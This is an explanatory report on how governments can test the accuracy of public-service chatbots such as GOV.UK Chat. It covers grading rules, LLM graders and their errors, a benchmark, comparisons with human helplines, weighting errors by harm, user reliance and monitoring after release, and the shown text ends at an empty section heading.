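| Answer | The source supports every fact | All necessary facts are present | Acting on the first line does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the Self Assessment deadline | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Gives the Self Assessment deadline, then explains the rule for companies further down | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "That depends on whether your charity is a trust or a company. Which is it?" | Pass | Fail | Pass |

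On a test made up of these three answers, the chatbot would score 100 percent for supported facts and 33 percent under each of the other rules. The one answer that passed the completeness rule would fail the first-line rule.

A published score therefore means little unless readers know the grading rule. The Government Digital Service reports a score of 90 percent for GOV.UK Chat, which would probably be higher if its assessors did not also fail incomplete answers. The first-line rule is closest to what Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact recommended at the launch of the Open Data Institute's research. According to Computer Weekly, he wanted testers to judge trustworthiness from the perspective of the person relying on the information.

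### How often experts disagree

Even under an agreed rule, experts may disagree about which facts an answer must include. A charity with no tax to pay usually has to file a return only if HMRC asks for one. One tax adviser might insist that an answer about the filing deadline include this, while another might assume that anyone asking has already heard from HMRC. Real answers have also been disputed, as when Dan Neidle criticised GOV.UK Chat.

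Nobody appears to have published figures on how often benefits or tax experts disagree about the same chatbot answers. Researchers in other fields often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts each fail 10 answers out of 100. If they chose those answers at random, they would agree on about 82 of the 100. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82) \approx 0.44$. Both experts would report 90 percent accuracy, but they would have failed only five of the same answers.

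The nearest published figures on agreement between human assessors come from general tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 among people choosing the better of two answers on a broad range of topics, and 0.56 among people rating answers to technical questions on a three-level scale. Rating a single answer is closer to what a government's assessors do, so their agreement may well be closer to 0.56, but that is a guess.

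A department could measure how often assessors disagree by having two experts separately grade the same 200 answers. If each expert spent five minutes per answer, this would take only about 33 hours of expert time in total. The experts could then discuss the answers they graded differently and make the grading rule more precise. Without this check, a department cannot tell whether a two-point change in accuracy comes from the chatbot or from a change of assessor.

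### How a model grader computes a score

Because expert time is expensive, many teams, including GOV.UK Chat's, use a language model to score factual precision (the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct) and factual recall (the share of the necessary facts it gives).

To compute these scores, a model splits the reference answer and the chatbot's answer into individual claims, then judges whether the reference supports each of the chatbot's claims. An ordinary program then counts the results.

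Suppose the reference answer to the charity's question contains four facts: trusts use Self Assessment, their online deadline is 31 January, companies send a company tax return, and that return is due after 12 months. The chatbot's answer contains the two facts about trusts and adds that late filers may pay a penalty. The reference doesn't mention penalties, so the grader counts that claim as unsupported, although it is true. Then

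$$\text{precision} = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 67\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \tfrac{2}{4} = 50\% .$$

Testers often combine the two into one number, called F1, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 57\% .$$

These measures give partial credit for supported and necessary facts, but they count every fact equally and ignore their order. An answer would get the same score whether it put the rule for companies first or in the last paragraph. Testers who care about the first line have to grade it separately.

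### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* applies this method to questions about British public services. The researchers collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and reference answers from each page. The model wrote each question in the voice of an invented person with a given age, education, income and region, and the researchers used Reddit posts as a guide to how people write. After cleaning the data, they had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs covering all 16 topics on the GOV.UK home page. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice.

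The researchers tested 11 models. Seven answered 7,355 questions each, and the other four, all from OpenAI, answered 500 each. The models answered from what they had learned in training, without being given any GOV.UK pages. A small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, split the answers into facts and checked them. The table shows five models' F1 scores, out of 100, and how many more claims their answers made than the reference answers did.

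| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims per answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3 | 92.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 92.3 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 89.7 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 26.9 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT o3 had the highest median of the 11 models but a lower mean than Claude 4.5 Haiku, because its typical answer was nearly perfect but its bad answers were much worse than Haiku's. A government choosing between the two would learn more from the share of answers that scored very low than from the median, which favours the model with the worse failures.

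The models almost never abstained. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above what false alarms would produce. In its summary of the research, the Open Data Institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice. City of Amsterdam staff who helped design a test of models for Dutch government use similarly accepted a model's failure to answer if the model was honest about its limits, according to *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests of more than 30 models, those that knew more were not necessarily better at admitting ignorance, so a test of factual accuracy alone would not show which models admit it.

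#### The effect of shorter answers

The Open Data Institute also reported that models became less accurate when researchers made them more concise. After the researchers showed each model three example answers, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B changed most, with its extra claims falling from 8.4 to 5.0 and its score from 84.2 to 79.7. But four other models made more claims after seeing the examples and scored higher.

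The scoring formula may explain part of the drop. It calculates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 100 percent. A long answer that restates three facts in six ways can therefore get full recall on a four-fact reference even though it omits the fourth. Claude 4.5 Haiku's mean score implies that the grader accepted at least 77 percent of its claims on average. If a typical reference answer had ten facts, the model made about 27 claims, and the grader found support for roughly 20 of them in those ten facts. Either many of these claims were repetitions or the grader was lenient. A shorter answer repeats less, so it can score lower even if it is just as useful to the reader.

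#### How much the benchmark shows now

The reference answers are a weakness because a model wrote them and the scoring treats them as correct. In one sample from the paper, an invented employer who is under 18 asks how to fund an employee's tax refund, and the answer says a refund usually takes three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details. One of the three example answers shown to the models tells parents that the government tops up their tax-free childcare payments by 20 percent, but the government adds £2 for every £8 a parent pays in, which is 25 percent. A model that gets such a detail right can lose marks for contradicting the reference.

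The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the 11 models under test. It came third, ahead of much larger models, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The same model gave a user the false information that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. The researchers compared 100 of the grading system's outputs with human judgements and found only minor differences over which facts the reference supported, but they give no agreement rate.

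The questions are also easier in some ways than real ones, because each can be answered from a single page, while a real user may need information from several. But the models had a harder task than a government chatbot, which can search the official pages, and developers have since released much stronger models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a government chatbot is today. A department can still test its own chatbot on the public questions, as long as experts first check the reference answers and update them for changes in the rules.

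### Whether model graders agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that model graders often reach moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varies greatly with the task, the grading rules and the model. Results in law are similar. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Kappa was 0.45 for predicting the outcome. The correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' was 0.77 for whether the verdicts matched but only 0.45 for whether the facts did. The paper describes this agreement as robust, but it would be worrying for a government chatbot, because most of the grader's job is checking facts and two graders with a kappa of about 0.45 can disagree on half of the failures.

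Combining several graders can help. *GPBam* cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with the best single model. But graders that make the same mistakes add little to one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model graders were all wrong on 5.1 percent of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula for repeated runs of one question also applies here, and it shows that the nine were worth only

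$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent graders. Using a different type of program may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised grading models with general language models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model.

Errors that the grader shares with the chatbot are more dangerous, because they raise the chatbot's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined graders that used their own answers to judge other models. When both gave the same wrong answer, the grader marked it correct. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family. If a grader's own answer is that a gift of a house can never lead to capital gains tax, it will mark the same wrong answer from a chatbot as correct.

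A reference answer written by experts gives some protection against grading errors, because the grader only has to compare two texts, which doesn't require legal knowledge. But when there is no reference answer, as with most questions users ask after release, a model grader may make the same mistake as the chatbot.

### When the grader changes

A team that replaces the model grading its chatbot can get a different score even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays. On essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although their marks correlated with human marks about equally well. All five version changes in the study made the grading harsher or more lenient, one of them by 133 points. Grading each essay several times made the marks more stable but no more accurate.

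A newer model is not always a stricter or better grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models as graders of machine learning research proposals. One newer model, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

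Both studies recommend keeping a fixed set of items and regrading it whenever the grader changes. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 gradings that also detects whether the new grader ranks items differently or has stopped distinguishing between them. A team cannot always keep its old grader instead, because suppliers withdraw models, as one did during Sunkavalli's study.

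An unchanged grader can also become less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader may agree with people less often when users start asking different questions, and that rewriting its instructions to correct known mistakes can cause new ones. A department therefore needs both old and recent answers in its fixed set.

### Correcting a score for grader error

If a team knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can adjust the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula first developed for medical screening. Let $g$ be the share of good answers that the grader passes, $b$ the share of bad answers that it rejects, and $p$ the share of all answers that it passes. The chatbot's true accuracy is then

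$$\frac{p + b - 1}{g + b - 1} .$$

Suppose the grader passes 90 percent of good answers and rejects 70 percent of bad ones. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 90 percent would get a raw score of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84$ percent. One with a true accuracy of 60 percent would get 66 percent. The grader understates the good chatbot's accuracy and overstates the poor one's, so a difference of 30 points looks like 18. Putting 84 percent into the formula gives the true accuracy of $(0.84 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 90$ percent.

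Experts have to grade some answers to measure $g$ and $b$, and those grades may be more useful on their own. Suppose experts grade 200 random answers and find 180 good and 20 bad, and the model grades another 1,000. The experts' score of 90 percent has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The corrected score has a margin of about 8.3 points, because the experts' sample gives only rough estimates of $g$ and $b$. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that, even with unlimited machine grading, the correction beats expert grading alone for a chatbot that is 90 percent accurate only if the grader is right on about 93 percent of both good and bad answers. None of the seven graders they tested on one popular benchmark was accurate enough to beat human grading, though one was on an easier benchmark.

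Another method starts from the experts' score and uses the model only to adjust it. If the model passes 86 percent of the answers that the experts graded but only 84 percent of a much larger set, the larger set is probably slightly harder for the chatbot. The team then lowers the experts' score of 90 percent by up to two points, depending on how well the model's grades predict the experts'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this method works better with weak graders.

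Both methods can fail if a team measures the grader's mistakes on one set of answers and applies the correction to another. Fiedler describes a grader that was much better at judging one model's biology answers than another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better one was worse. A department comparing two versions of its chatbot should therefore have experts grade a sample of answers from each. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found a similar problem with subsets of a test. Because the subsets were easier than the full set used to measure the grader's errors, 30 of 35 corrected scores came out above 100 percent. Likewise, a department should not correct its score on tax questions with error rates measured across all topics.

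### When automated grades can support a release

Automated grading is most reliable when the check is exact, such as whether the router chose the right label or whether an answer about tax-free childcare contains "£100,000". It is also useful during development, when a team compares many versions on the same questions and can read the answers whose grades changed. When deciding whether to release a version, a department can use automated grading to make its estimate of average accuracy more precise, if experts have graded a random sample of that version's answers.

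A model grader is much better at finding severe errors than at showing that they are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, and the grader catches 90 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of the other answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags about 209, nine of which contain severe errors. Experts can read those 209 in about 17 hours to find the errors that need repair. But the grader also passes about 9,800 answers, one of which contains a severe error, and experts who read 500 of these at random would have only a 5 percent chance of finding it. The 90 percent catch rate is also hard to establish, because measuring it requires many known severe errors, and the known ones may be the easiest to catch.

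A department can reasonably delay a release because of a poor automated score, since a false alarm only takes up the time experts spend checking it. Before it approves a release on a good score, experts should confirm the score on their own random sample and should themselves read the answers on topics where a mistake could lead someone to lose a benefit or a home.

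## How accurate is accurate enough

Two officials can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to release a chatbot. Suppose experts confirm that it answers 90 percent of questions accurately, the figure the British government reports for GOV.UK Chat. One official wants to release it because the human helpline gets only 80 percent right (an invented figure). The other wants to wait because the government web page gives the right rule every time.

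People in this debate use four standards. Some would release a chatbot if it is more accurate than the helpline, and others if it is more accurate than the consumer chatbots people would otherwise ask. A third group wants it to be as good as the published page, and a fourth wants it to cause no serious harm, whatever its average score.

### How accurate human advisers are

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit of the tax agency's phone lines. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls asking general questions about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. They also graded a representative sample of the agency's recorded calls, in which real callers asked general questions and questions about their own accounts.

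| Subject | Test calls, accurate | Test calls, complete | Real callers' general questions, accurate | Real callers' account questions, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Advisers did much worse on the auditors' questions than on real callers' general questions, probably because the auditors asked only about tax and benefit rules, while some real callers just wanted contact details for another office. The auditors' calls therefore resemble a directed test, while the recordings of real calls are closer to a random sample of what people ask.

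The agency accepted the findings but played some down. Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its notes for a parliamentary hearing, describes the 167 calls as a small sample and says that general enquiries make up only about 20 percent of calls. The 17 percent figure comes from even fewer calls, because the 167 covered all three subjects. But if a third of them concerned individual taxes, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and advisers would still be wrong most of the time. The agency also said the audit had confirmed the agency's own figure of 94 percent for account questions. That is roughly true for individual taxes and benefits but not for business taxes, where the auditors found 71 percent.

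A helpline's own quality scores are a poor benchmark for a chatbot. The agency had reported accuracy and call quality of over 87 percent since 2019. In the sample of evaluations that the auditors checked, the agency had rated every business tax call accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90 percent of those calls accurate and only 50 percent complete. One evaluator had assessed a single answer and marked the whole call accurate, although the adviser's other answers were wrong.

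In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 420 test calls to the helpline for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. It got accurate answers to 61 percent of the calls, inaccurate answers to 29 percent and no answer to the rest.

### Whether chatbots do better than people

The Canadian auditors also put six tax questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which got two right. Publicly available AI tools got five right. Charlie was a rule-based system at the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its score is weak evidence about chatbots built on language models. With only six questions, a tool that gets five right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 36 to 99 percent.

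Canada.ca (2025) reports accuracy of 94, 95 and 96.7 percent in three successive trials of AI Answers, a chatbot for the Canadian federal government's website. Users asked 7,851 questions in total, and experts evaluated 30 percent of them. The Canada Revenue Agency switched its chatbot, Charlie, to a generative model in November 2025 and reported about 90 percent accuracy in testing before release. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency said it could not confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. But a random sample of several hundred interactions would be enough to estimate it.

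These scores make it plausible that a good chatbot beats the average adviser on general tax questions, as the British minister Ian Murray claimed for GOV.UK Chat. They do not prove it, because the advisers and the chatbots answered different questions and different people graded the answers. The comparison also depends on which adviser score one uses. GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent is far above the 56 percent that Canadian advisers scored on the auditors' benefits questions, but almost the same as the 89 percent they scored on real callers' general benefits questions.

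A fair comparison would put several hundred questions from recorded calls to both advisers and the chatbot. Experts would then grade written versions of the answers without knowing which came from a person. No government appears to have published such a trial.

Even that trial would leave out part of what a helpline does. Public Sector Network argues for comparing complete services, because an adviser can ask for more information, look up the caller's circumstances or pass the question to a specialist. About 80 percent of the Canadian agency's calls concern a particular taxpayer's file, which a general chatbot cannot access.

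On the other hand, advisers can help only the callers who reach them. The Auditor General of Canada found that just over 10 million of the more than 32 million calls the agency received in 2024–25 reached an adviser, after an average wait of about 31 minutes. For many callers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot was no answer. This argument is much weaker if a government uses the chatbot as a reason to cut its phone lines. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from a British accountancy body, says it is unclear whether the government sees GOV.UK Chat as adding to other forms of contact or replacing them, although the government has promised to keep helplines for people who need them.

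Governments can also give the chatbot to the advisers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots' answers were accurate. Advisers can still ask questions and see the caller's file, but the queue will shorten only if calls become quicker.

### Consumer chatbots and the published page

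If GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than consumer chatbots on government questions, as the Government Digital Service says, people who switch from them should get fewer wrong answers. But consumer chatbots change every few months, so a government that relies on this comparison has to repeat it with current models. The official chatbot may also attract people who would otherwise have read the guidance or phoned, and for them it should be compared with those alternatives.

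The published page is a more demanding standard. GOV.UK Chat's assessors already grade each answer against it. An official who required the chatbot as a whole to meet that standard would have to reject a version that fails on one answer in ten.

Even if a government website is correct, people may reach the wrong conclusion because they open the wrong page or miss the paragraph that applies to them. To compare the chatbot with the website fairly, researchers could give people realistic problems with known answers, have half use the chatbot and half the website, and count how many in each group reach the right decision. A chatbot that makes some mistakes could still get better results if the website confuses people badly enough.

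### Scattered errors and shared errors

A helpline and a chatbot with the same accuracy can do different kinds of damage. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask about each of ten rules. Each helpline adviser has one rule wrong, and the mistakes are spread evenly, so a tenth of advisers are wrong about any given rule. The chatbot always gets the same rule wrong and the other nine right. Both are 90 percent accurate and mislead 10,000 people a year, but the helpline misleads 1,000 people about each rule, while the chatbot misleads everyone who asks about one rule.

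The helpline misleads 1,000 people about each rule. Someone who calls twice has a 1 percent chance of getting the wrong answer both times and an 18 percent chance of getting two different answers, which would alert them to a problem. The chatbot misleads all 10,000 people who ask about one rule, and asking again does not help. If that rule concerns a disability benefit, all the harm falls on disabled people.

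Real helplines are less reassuring than this example. When only 17 percent of answers are accurate, a caller who rings again will usually get another wrong answer. Advisers with the same training, or who misread the same guidance, may also give the same wrong answer, although the Canadian audit does not report how often this happened.

Errors that a chatbot repeats to many users are easier to correct than a helpline's, because one successful repair reaches every later user, while a helpline has to retrain its staff. In 2024–25 the Canadian agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour per adviser. Neither repairing a chatbot nor retraining staff helps people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The auditors found that when an evaluation had identified an inaccurate answer, the agency did nothing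 to give the caller the correct one.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

An accuracy score counts every wrong answer equally, but sending someone to the wrong form is much less serious than causing them to lose a benefit. To take this into account, a department can estimate expected harm. If a share $e_s$ of answers contains an error of severity $s$, and such an error costs the user $c_s$ on average, the expected harm per question is

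$$H = \sum_s e_s c_s .$$

This invented example compares two chatbots that each answer 1,000 questions.

| Consequence of the error | Cost to the user | Errors by the 90% accurate chatbot | Errors by the 95% accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wasted journey | £5 | 85 | 40 |
| A late-filing penalty | £100 | 14 | 5 |
| A lost benefit | £3,000 | 1 | 5 |
| All errors | | 100 | 50 |
| Total harm | | £4,825 | £15,700 |

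The more accurate chatbot makes half as many mistakes but does more than three times as much harm. This could happen if the less accurate one handles routine questions badly but asks for missing facts before it says whether someone qualifies for a benefit, while the more accurate one immediately answers yes or no.

The £3,000 is a guess, but the more accurate chatbot does more harm as long as losing a benefit costs the user more than about £281. The conclusion depends more on the number of severe errors, which is hard to measure. If one chatbot makes one severe error in a random test of 1,000 questions and the other makes five, the difference could be luck, so testers would need many more high-harm questions to be sure which is safer.

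Someone also has to decide how to measure the harm from errors. Adding up losses in pounds counts £3,000 lost by a wealthy landlord the same as £3,000 lost by someone who needs it for rent, though most people would probably give the second loss more weight. These are political judgements, which a testing team should not make alone.

The standard of no serious harm spares the team from putting a value on each error, but no sample of answers can show that a chatbot will never make a serious mistake. A workable version sets a very low limit on severe errors and sends users to a person or an official page on any topic where the team cannot show that the chatbot meets that limit. A chatbot could then give wrong opening hours fairly often and still pass, as long as it did not wrongly tell people they had no right to a benefit.

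### What people do with an answer

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so the harm also depends on how much users trust the chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a consumer chatbot is wrong 15 percent of the time and 40 percent of its users act without checking. Out of 1,000 users, 60 act on a wrong answer. If an official chatbot is wrong only 10 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its users trust it enough to act without checking, then 70 out of 1,000 act on a wrong answer, even though the official chatbot is more accurate.

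The Government Digital Service found that some early users of GOV.UK Chat thought its answers had to be accurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or expected to spot any errors themselves. Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat worked well enough. The team then showed a series of timed messages in the chat and made users choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these and other changes, most research participants understood that answers could be wrong.

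The Government Digital Service team cut the chatbot's three introductory messages to one to fit the app's smaller screens, according to *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). New users also see three short screens, the second of which says that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the sources. Users told the team that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government. The team does not report how many app users understand the risk of mistakes after seeing the shorter version.

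People can understand a warning and still not act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users doubt, check or rely on an answer. It finds that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a warning did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

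Training may not enable users to catch a chatbot's errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into one group's suggestions, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. If trained doctors miss errors in their own field, a warning screen will probably not enable a first-time claimant to find them.

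Links to sources seem more useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Explanations made them rely more on both. But a link helps only if the page includes the condition the answer left out and the user reads it.

Blanchard and colleagues also found promising results for warnings about where a system tends to fail. A government chatbot could tell parents that the limit for tax-free childcare applies to adjusted net income rather than salary, which would give them something specific to check. Few of the studies in the review involved an organisation's own chatbot in real use, so all these results may differ for a government chatbot.

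Users can also do badly when the model is good. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models are now old, but part of the problem was communication between people and models. For instance, users left out important details, and newer models can overcome this only by asking for them.

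A government test that puts complete, well-worded questions to a chatbot may overstate how much the chatbot helps the public. Evaluators cannot detect this by measuring user satisfaction. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car were happier with a language model than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

### Who bears the loss

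The British government's terms leave most of the risk with the user. DSIT tells GOV.UK Chat users that they "are responsible for checking the accuracy" of the chatbot's answers. The wider terms in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, which also cover the chatbot, say that the app does not publish advice and that users should get professional advice before acting on its content. As far as the law allows, the government accepts no liability for losses, including lost benefits, but it may still be liable for death or injury caused by its negligence and for fraudulent misrepresentation.

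These terms conflict with how the government promotes the chatbot. Its launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers" instead of a call to a helpline. Canada has a similar conflict. Its Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete and accurate information, but the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* tells people to use the chatbot's information "at your own risk".

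In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held a private company responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

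People who rely on a government's mistake often have a weaker claim, because officials cannot usually change the law by misstating it. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the statute did not allow them.

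British courts sometimes hold the tax authority to what it has told a taxpayer. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), the court held that the taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts and that the authority's statement must have been "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Someone who told the chatbot only about their pension, and was reminded to check the answer, would probably struggle to meet this test. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers but says they remain responsible for complying with the rules. A screenshot may help someone argue against a penalty, but the tax itself would normally still be due.

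The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) that the problem goes beyond occasional mistakes. They studied the US tax authority's online assistant, which leads users through fixed questions instead of generating text. To make the law easy to follow, such tools present complicated or unsettled rules as if they were simple, a practice Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity". Some answers are more favourable to the taxpayer than the law is, and others less. People who follow an unfavourable answer may pay too much without finding out, while those who can afford an adviser learn about the exceptions.

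The published page is an imperfect standard for testing a chatbot's answers. If the page leaves out an exception, a chatbot that follows it will get full marks and still mislead everyone the exception applies to. The page would mislead them too, but the chatbot makes the general rule look like an answer about their own case. Testers can find such errors only by checking some answers against the law.

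If users bear the losses from a chatbot's errors, the government has less financial reason to prevent severe ones, so it should accept fewer of them before release. It could also take on part of the loss, for example by promising not to penalise anyone who gave the chatbot the relevant facts and followed its answer. This promise would cost the government little if severe errors are as rare as it believes.

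## Testing that continues after release, and a full test regime

Whatever standard a department chooses, a test before release shows only that one version of the chatbot met it when tested. People who hold the fourth view conclude that a department must keep checking the chatbot's quality for as long as it is in use. CDDO takes this position for the British government, writing that evaluation "isn't about proving it works once".

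The case for continuing to test after release rests partly on how quickly the system changes. Suppose a team rewrites the chatbot's instructions every month, the supplier retires the model after a year, and editors update the source pages every day. A year after release, the public would be using a chatbot with almost none of the parts that the testers examined.

Public use also exposes failures that testing before release can miss. A random sample of questions can easily miss a topic that accounts for one in 5,000. But if the public asks ten million questions a year, nearly 40 a week will be about that topic, and a team that looks for them can find a consistent failure within days.

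The drawback is that this evidence comes from people with real problems, some of whom will have acted on a wrong answer. Drift, meaning change in the chatbot's behaviour after testing, may also be slower than the argument implies. Full Fact, for instance, put questions to consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks and found little clear inconsistency. A department could reasonably retest every week at first, then less often if little changes.

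### Four sources of drift

Drift can come from the model, the source pages, the instructions or the users' questions.

A supplier can replace the model behind a general product name without telling its customers. GOV.UK Chat reduces this risk by requesting a dated version, which DSIT lists as the Claude Sonnet 4 release of 14 May 2025. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used only the general name for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yorke, a researcher at University College London, had the model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics under several setups in April 2026, then reran one setup five times in September. Yorke therefore could not tell how far the differences between the two rounds came from the setup and how far from a change in the model.

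To detect a change in the model, a team can put a fixed set of questions to the chatbot every day and count the answers whose conclusion differs from the day before. Some will differ by chance. In Yorke's five unchanged runs, any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.8 percent of the questions. If a team uses 500 questions and normally sees ten changes a day, and the changes are independent, chance alone will produce 20 or more only about once in 290 days, so 20 is a sensible threshold for investigating. The team should also compare each day's answers with the ones that experts approved at release, because a gradual change may never produce 20 differences from one day to the next.

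When a source page changes, the chatbot's answers should usually change too. The team can link each test to the pages it depends on, so that publishing an update triggers the test. An expert has to update the reference answer at the same time, or a chatbot that correctly applies the new rule will fail the test.

Testing is harder when an official page becomes less accurate. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, a claim that large studies have repeatedly contradicted. A chatbot that followed the new page would still pass a test that compares its answers with official pages, so testers also have to check some answers against evidence from outside the government's site.

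The team itself changes the instructions, so these changes are the easiest to track, provided that it logs every edit and nobody can alter the live system without leaving a record. Rewriting the instructions can also disrupt the monitoring. Yorke tried a rule that sent an output to a human reviewer if a confidence score taken from the model fell below 0.99. Across eight setups with almost the same accuracy, the rule flagged from 0.9 to 41 percent of outputs. This may be partly because the procedure sometimes read the score before the model had reached its answer. Even so, a team that uses such a rule has to recalibrate it after every rewrite, or the rule may send reviewers almost no outputs.

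The users' questions change with the season, the news and the law. A team can compare the share of questions on each topic in the test set, $u_k$, with the share this month, $v_k$, by computing

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |u_k - v_k| .$$

Suppose the test set was 50 percent housing questions, 30 percent disability and 20 percent childcare, but after a new childcare scheme launches, the shares among users' questions are 40, 25 and 35 percent. Then $D = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 5 + 15) = 15$ percentage points, and the team should reweight its scores and test more childcare questions. The measure misses changes within a topic. If parents switch from asking about the old scheme to asking about the new one, $D$ stays at zero, so someone also has to read the new questions that least resemble any in the test set.

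### America.gov's first two days

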